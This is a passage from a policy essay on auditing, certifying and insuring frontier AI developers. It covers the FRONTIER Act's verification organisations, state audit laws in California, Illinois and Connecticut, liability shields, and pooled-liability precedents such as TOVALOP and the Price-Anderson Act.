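- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) with a licence from the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough, since a company can follow a weak plan perfectly.

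At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to negotiate a softer version. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

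To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The department would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified proved not safe enough, unless the IVO had recommended the right corrections and the developer had ignored them. Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that officials would choose when to use it. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the IVOs were independent.

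The bill does less about who chooses and pays the IVO. The developer would select its own. The bill forbids developers to make payment for the yearly audits depend on the result, but its section on IVOs has no such rule and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even with a flat fee, a developer could hire a more agreeable IVO the next time. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a seriously injured victim, or a dead victim's representative, could prove wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but this immunity would leave a merely careless IVO with little to fear apart from losing its licence.

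*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Others in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A late November summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says that none of the proposals in Congress for compulsory audits had become law.

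#### What the states have done

Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the same summary. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies these audits as the main difference between the Illinois measure, SB 315, and similar laws in California and New York.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Sen. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 the first framework of its type in the country.

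A registry is usually a weaker check than a licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a process for auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow minimum standards when auditing under state laws. Enrolment lets the public see who does this work, and the state could use the list to exclude an auditor who behaved badly. But enrolment does not show that an auditor can find a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

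#### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would address a weakness that remained in Gujarat even under the new rules. Auditors there arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters just for the visit. An evaluator who works inside a developer for months can see how it trains a model and whether staff follow the safety rules near a deadline.

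But the evaluator also spends those months with the people being evaluated. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's site inspectors also work alongside the people they check, but they are public employees and the utility cannot replace them. An AI developer could decline to renew an evaluator's contract, so embedded evaluators need protection from dismissal even more than visiting auditors do.

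For now, embedded evaluators depend on what companies volunteer. Rubio-Licht reports that the FRONTIER Act would make such evaluators compulsory, though the bill itself requires only continuing assessment and prompt access to staff, records and systems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but cannot by themselves change a company's behaviour. Among other things, she wants agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems that tests find.

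#### AVERI's four levels

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work out what a good audit should involve. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors have little time and limited access, much as in the outside tests developers already commission. At higher levels, they get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. An audit at the fourth level would be continuous, and thorough enough to detect a developer trying to deceive its auditors, so rival governments could rely on it in a treaty.

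These levels would make certificates easier to compare. If the auditors that companies hire under the White House agreement had to state the level, a buyer could tell whether an auditor had run a few quick tests or fully examined the training records.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that AVERI cannot require anyone to use its scale and does not plan to carry out audits. Its funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Fathom campaigns for compulsory verification, and the AI Underwriting Company, as an insurer of AI risks, has a use for better audits. These donors are more likely to want strict audits than lenient ones, but they may favour the kind of audit system they promote.

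### Should developers choose their own auditors?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, makes the main argument against letting developers choose their auditors. It accepts that private specialists may write better technical rules than a legislature and keep them more up to date. But it objects that under the FRONTIER Act and similar plans, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so an IVO with high standards could lose business to one with lower standards. The essay proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would examine developers before covering them, and an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money.

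Supporters of IVOs reply that the expertise is in the private sector. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using the knowledge, capacity and competitive incentives of specialists while the Commerce Department sets the conditions for a licence. This is a good argument for private auditors, but not for letting the developer choose among them, since a public body could assign the same specialists.

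Cost, delay and security are better reasons to let developers choose. An auditor who already knows a company's systems can start at once, whereas a newcomer may need weeks to learn them. Each additional firm with access to a model is also another place from which someone could steal it. An assigning body could limit these problems by appointing an auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years. Better audits would still cost more. In Gujarat the central pool paid almost twice what factories reported paying for their own auditors, because the old price did not cover the work.

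Fathom relies mostly on competition. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" whom the government holds accountable for real-world outcomes. He argued in an earlier proposal, *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, that governments should set the goals and let private regulators experiment with ways to meet them. He cites Fathom's polls, in which 65 percent of voters would trust a coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts to develop rules for AI, compared with 45 percent for the federal government. The polls may show that such a coalition would be popular, but they don't measure how strict its auditors would be.

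Competition pushes auditors to supply whatever their customers want. In Gujarat the customers wanted a clean report, and auditors competed to supply one as cheaply as possible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this, and it would work well if lenient IVOs were quickly found out. But catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before anything happened. The Cato Institute prefers auditors without government licences, which would remove the threat altogether.

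Insurance has difficulties too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which models a business uses or whether its safety controls exist, so they can't set a sensible price. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. That analysis concerns businesses that use AI, but an insurer could learn more about a handful of developers. It would still need auditors to do so, but it would want them to be accurate.

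| Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Quick to arrange, and the auditor may already know the company | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again |
| An independent body, at random or in rotation | Developers, through a common fund | Leniency does not win more work | Few auditors are qualified, and the body itself could be captured |
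| An insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer loses money if the audit is too generous | Insurers lack the data to price the risk and may refuse cover |
| A public agency, using its own inspectors | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Inspectors have no client to please and can have legal powers | Low public salaries and political pressure |

The common fund has the strongest evidence behind it, because an experiment in Gujarat measured the results of a very similar arrangement. It would also help when auditors are scarce, since even if only three firms were qualified, paying them from a fund and repeating some of their tests would remove part of their incentive to please the developer. CAISI could do the repeat tests, which would take far fewer staff than auditing every model itself.

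SAFA should not run the fund unless its founders give up control over appointments, since they would otherwise be choosing their own auditors through a committee. A public agency could run it instead, or a board on which developers have no vote. Such a board would still need someone to act on a bad report, as browser makers do. Brundage told Fortune that large businesses buying AI models might demand audits before signing a contract. These buyers could also publish a list of auditors whose work they accept. A bank would probably use that power to protect itself from fraud and faulty software, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model can help someone make a virus.

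## Could such a body settle who pays for harm?

Even an honestly audited model will sometimes cause harm, and someone has to bear the loss. A self-governing body can settle who pays only among its own members. SAFA's founders could sign a contract to share the cost of accidents, or to send their disputes with each other to arbitration, but only a law could take away an outsider's right to sue them.

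Customers are a partial exception. The family whose money went to a hotel that doesn't exist may have accepted the travel agency's terms when it booked. American courts generally enforce clauses that send a customer's claim to arbitration, and a body could require all its members to use the same clause. But if a criminal uses a model to empty the bank account of someone who has never used the model, that person has signed nothing and can sue the developer, whatever the industry has decided. The body could offer the victim money to drop the claim, and a quick and fair offer would settle many cases, but the victim could refuse.

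### Certificates that protect a developer in court

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongly caused the injury. In 2025 Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed letting AI developers earn protection from such claims. He describes the system in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

1. A state legislature authorises its attorney general or a commission to license private regulators that are expert and independent of the industry.
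2. A developer that wants protection picks one of these regulators and meets its published standards for safety and security.
3. The regulator audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying.
4. A certified developer has a safe harbour from all tort liability in that state, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The state reviews the regulators from time to time. If it revokes a negligent regulator's licence, every developer that the regulator certified loses protection.

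Fathom has a similar model, limited to claims for personal injury and property damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers a narrower version that protects developers only when a customer misuses their model. It would protect a developer whose customer used the model to write fraudulent emails, but probably not one whose model paid the wrong hotel by itself.

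Ball thinks courts are bad at deciding who pays for harm, because judges and juries would have to settle technical questions on which the best experts disagree. He also argues that tort law can discourage companies from disclosing dangers. A careless company generally pays only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, so a company that discovers a rare danger that would be expensive to fix has a reason not to tell anyone.

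Because several regulators would compete for developers, the most lenient might win. Ball's fifth step is meant to prevent this, since a developer that chose a lax regulator would risk losing its protection, along with every other developer under that regulator. This is a real deterrent, but officials might hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits because of one company's misconduct. It also wouldn't help the first victims if, as in California's original bill, protection depends on whether the model had a certificate on the day of the injury, because nobody could then sue over the accident that exposed the lax regulator.

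### What became of California's bill

California's SB 813 began as the first attempt to put this idea into law. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on 30 August and that the governor signed it on 9 September, although AI Frontiers reported that it failed in the 2026 session. The confusion is understandable, because the bill had lost its liability shield months earlier.

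The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the original bill, under which a certificate would have protected the developer, and any business using the model, against claims for injury and property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. The state's chamber of commerce and its consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

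To meet the committee's objections, the bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Another committee held the bill back that May. The version that returned in January 2026 had neither the shield nor the presumption, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

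The bill also lost its multistakeholder body. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a planned seven-member commission with seats for large and small AI businesses, academics, civil society and workers, alongside the attorney general and the accountancy board. The final law gives the work to an ordinary state agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

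The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, but does not require anyone to have one. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. The clause may change little, because courts could already treat adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. It could even help the injured person, because once a developer mentions its audit, that person's lawyer will ask what problems the auditors found and whether the developer fixed them. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers, so no court will interpret the clause soon.

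Another California law, AB 316 (text also on CalMatters), does more to settle who answers for harm. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The travel agency and the developer could still blame each other for the lost hotel money, but neither could use the model's autonomy as a defense.

### Connecticut's pilot

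Connecticut has tried a middle course with a pilot that, according to AI Frontiers, it enacted in spring 2026 as part of a larger AI law. According to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of the bill as it stood that April, the consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers from July 2027 to June 2030. Each verifier must define the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure them.

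A developer could then use its verification as evidence when a private person sued over injury or property damage, but only if the state had approved the verifier to check for that kind of harm. Verification against fraud would not help in a poisoning case. This limit addresses the temptation to advertise a narrow certificate as a broad one. A developer could not use the evidence if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also could not use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

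The state's business association, CBIA, objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot provides no "true legal safe harbor". That is accurate, and it may keep developers away, since an audit costs money and the benefit in court is uncertain. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only eighteen months, which should be long enough to count participants but is probably too short to learn whether verification prevents rare and serious harm.

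| Design | What a certificate does when an injured person sues | When the developer loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defeats the claim | Intentional misconduct |
| Ball's newsletter | Defeats any tort claim | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| Ball's paper | Protects against claims over customers' misuse | Not compared here |
| Fathom's model | Defeats claims for injury and property damage | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
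| SB 813, April 2025 | Makes the court presume due care | The claimant produces contrary evidence |
| Connecticut's pilot | Counts as evidence, for approved risks only | Recklessness, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction |
| SB 813 as enacted | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No exceptions listed |

### Does a shield make developers less careful?

The Senate committee's main objection was that a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the standard required. Suppose the standard requires testing a model against known methods of extracting advice on viruses, and an engineer suspects that a new method would work but would need three months to investigate it. A developer that could be sued would have to weigh that time against the damages it might owe, while a shielded one could rely on its certificate and skip the investigation. The committee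 thought businesses using a certified model might not look for faults at all, because under the original bill they could lose their protection only for intentional misconduct.

Supporters reply that earning the certificate would require more than ordinary care, and that private regulators could raise their standards as new dangers appeared. Ball's exceptions would also expose a developer to liability if it knew of a serious fault and ignored it. This is a good answer for known dangers but a weaker one for dangers nobody has looked into, because failing to investigate a suspicion is often careless without being reckless. Limiting the shield to customers' misuse helps only partly, since using a model to help make a virus is also misuse.

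If the shield works as intended and the developer met the standard, the victim of an accident that the standard's drafters failed to foresee gets nothing from the developer. A law could avoid this by pairing the shield with a fund that pays victims without requiring them to prove fault. Neither Ball's outline nor Fathom's includes such a fund.

### Why the largest harms weigh too little

Even a developer with no legal protection from liability cannot pay more than it owns. Let *p* be the yearly probability of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *A* the developer's assets. The expected yearly loss to society is *p* × *H*, while the developer's expected yearly payment is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

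Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm.

- Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year.
- The developer's expected payment is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million a year.

A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would be worth twice that much to society, but the developer would spend $300 million more than it saved. Reducing the harm from $100 billion to $40 billion also wouldn't lower the developer's expected payments, because either sum would bankrupt it.

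Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It applies less to a company as rich as Google than to a start-up, and managers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including conscience and fear of prison. But *A* may be smaller than it looks. Much of an AI company's value lies in its share price, which would collapse after a disaster. A company can also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns little.

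Shipping faced a version of this problem in March 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. American law let a shipowner limit its liability to the value of what survived the voyage. The owner claimed that only one lifeboat, worth $50, had survived. Britain and France eventually settled for a total of £3 million.

### How tanker owners paid for oil spills

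Seven oil companies responded in January 1969 with the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP, which took effect that October. They wanted to show that the industry could pay for its spills before governments imposed differing national laws.

TOVALOP was a set of matching promises by tanker owners rather than a shared fund. If a member's tanker fouled a coast, the government cleaned it up and billed the owner. Unless the owner could prove it was not at fault, it had to pay reasonable costs up to $100 per ton of the ship's size or $10 million, whichever was less. Members had to show that they could afford this, usually through shipowners' mutual insurance clubs. A government that disagreed about the bill could go to arbitration.

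At first TOVALOP did not compensate fishermen or hotel owners who lost income. In 1971 the owners of oil cargoes added a second agreement, CRISTAL, which, unlike TOVALOP, had a common fund and raised the total available for a spill to $30 million. A 1978 revision of TOVALOP made tanker owners pay regardless of fault and extended payment to private victims.

TOVALOP eventually covered well over 90 percent of the world's tanker tonnage. Oil companies were the tanker owners' main customers, and their charter contracts commonly required a ship to belong to TOVALOP, so an owner that stayed out risked losing business. Cloud companies and large customers could put the same pressure on an AI developer without cover.

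Meanwhile, governments wrote two treaties. The 1969 Civil Liability Convention, in force from 1975, makes shipowners liable without proof of fault and requires them to insure. The 1971 Fund Convention, in force from 1978, provides additional compensation, funded by a levy on companies that receive oil by sea. Unlike a voluntary agreement, the treaties could limit what a victim could recover from the owner in court and collect money from companies that had not agreed to contribute. TOVALOP and CRISTAL continued to cover spills in countries that had not joined the treaties. The industry let both agreements lapse in February 1997, after stronger versions of the treaties had taken effect in 1996.

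TOVALOP is the best precedent for a voluntary scheme that pays outsiders. It got money to governments years before the treaties were ready, and it accustomed shipowners to paying. But the sums promised were small, and the insurers had long experience of shipwrecks, whereas an AI developer's insurer would have to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Pooled liability under the Price-Anderson Act

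The American nuclear industry faced that difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a large reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, combining $60 million of private insurance with a government promise of another $500 million. Starting in 1975, it replaced the government's share with a pool that the operators fund. The present system has two layers, and their amounts were last raised in 2023 and 2024.

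1. The operator of each large nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs, plus a 5 percent surcharge for legal costs. Nobody pays into the pool in advance, and an operator owes no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.

With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion, and the companies are not liable for anything above that. The Act says Congress will take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, but sets no money aside. In return for the cap, operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because it thought an assured fund was a fair substitute for the right to sue a company that might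 be bankrupt.

The first layer paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. The operators have never had to pay into the second, so nobody knows how smoothly they would do so. It is also unclear whether $16 billion is enough. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. Even without the cost of dismantling the reactors, the estimate is several times the American pool.

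A self-governing body could copy the second layer by contract. It could not copy the cap, because victims who had received their share of the pool could still sue for the rest of their losses. Without a cap, developers would have less reason to join, but the public would give up nothing in exchange for the pool.

### Six developers and a $100 billion accident

Suppose six developers each pledge $5 billion to a pool, and one developer's model causes $100 billion of harm. The pool would pay $30 billion, leaving $70 billion uncovered. Someone who lost $100,000 would receive $30,000 from the pool.

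The developer responsible could pay some of the remainder. If it started with $20 billion and has already paid its $5 billion pledge, victims could recover at most another $15 billion, leaving $55 billion unpaid. If a business that deployed the model or a company that hosted it was also at fault, courts might make it pay part of that. Taxpayers could cover the rest through disaster relief, as they often do after floods, but victims would bear any loss that remained.

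A government could promise in advance to cover the $70 billion and charge developers for the promise. If each of the six developers had a 1 percent chance a year of causing such an accident, the combined chance would be about 6 percent, and a fair price would be about $4.2 billion a year, or $700 million per developer. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the fair price would be $7 million each. Nobody knows which figure is closer, but charging any fee would at least make the subsidy visible.

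The pool also gives each member a strong reason to watch the others. With the same 1 percent risks, each developer expects to contribute about $300 million a year, of which $250 million is for accidents at the other five. How much reason it has to be careful itself depends on whether the law caps liability. Without a cap, an accident of its own would still cost it everything it has, an expected $200 million a year. If a statute capped liability at the pool, its own accident would cost it only its $5 billion pledge, an expected $50 million a year, and the $500 million safeguard would be even less worth buying.

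The pool could correct this by charging riskier members more, as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer does using private inspections, or by recovering money from a careless member. It would also have to ensure that members pay what they pledged. A catastrophe caused by one frontier model would probably reduce the value of all six companies just as the bills arrived, and a member might leave rather than pay. The contract should therefore require companies to honor their pledges for any accident that happened while they were members, and to set aside part of the money so that they cannot spend it on other things, such as chips.

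### What insurers will cover in 2026

Insurance can increase the money available without waiting for a pool, but ordinary insurers are moving cautiously. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm connected with generative AI from general business liability policies. If the travel agency's insurer used them, the agency's ordinary policy might not pay for the lost booking. Specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI failures.

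One difficulty is the lack of information, which CSIS described. Another is that many losses may occur at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely all burn down on the same night, whereas a single faulty update to a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders within hours. For a similar reason, home insurance policies have excluded nuclear accidents for decades.

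The compulsory insurance that AI Frontiers favours would improve precautions against harm up to the limit of the policy. Above that limit, the insurer, like a company with few assets, has no more to lose. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether the accident does $1 billion of harm or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to require a safeguard that would only reduce harm above $1 billion.

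A self-governing body could still make insurance easier to buy. It could require members to carry a minimum amount of it, as TOVALOP did, and give insurers anonymised incident records so that they could price the risk with less guesswork. For small losses, it could also run a claims office that paid first and let the companies argue about fault afterwards. The family with the missing hotel could then get its money back within weeks, and could still sue if the office rejected its claim.
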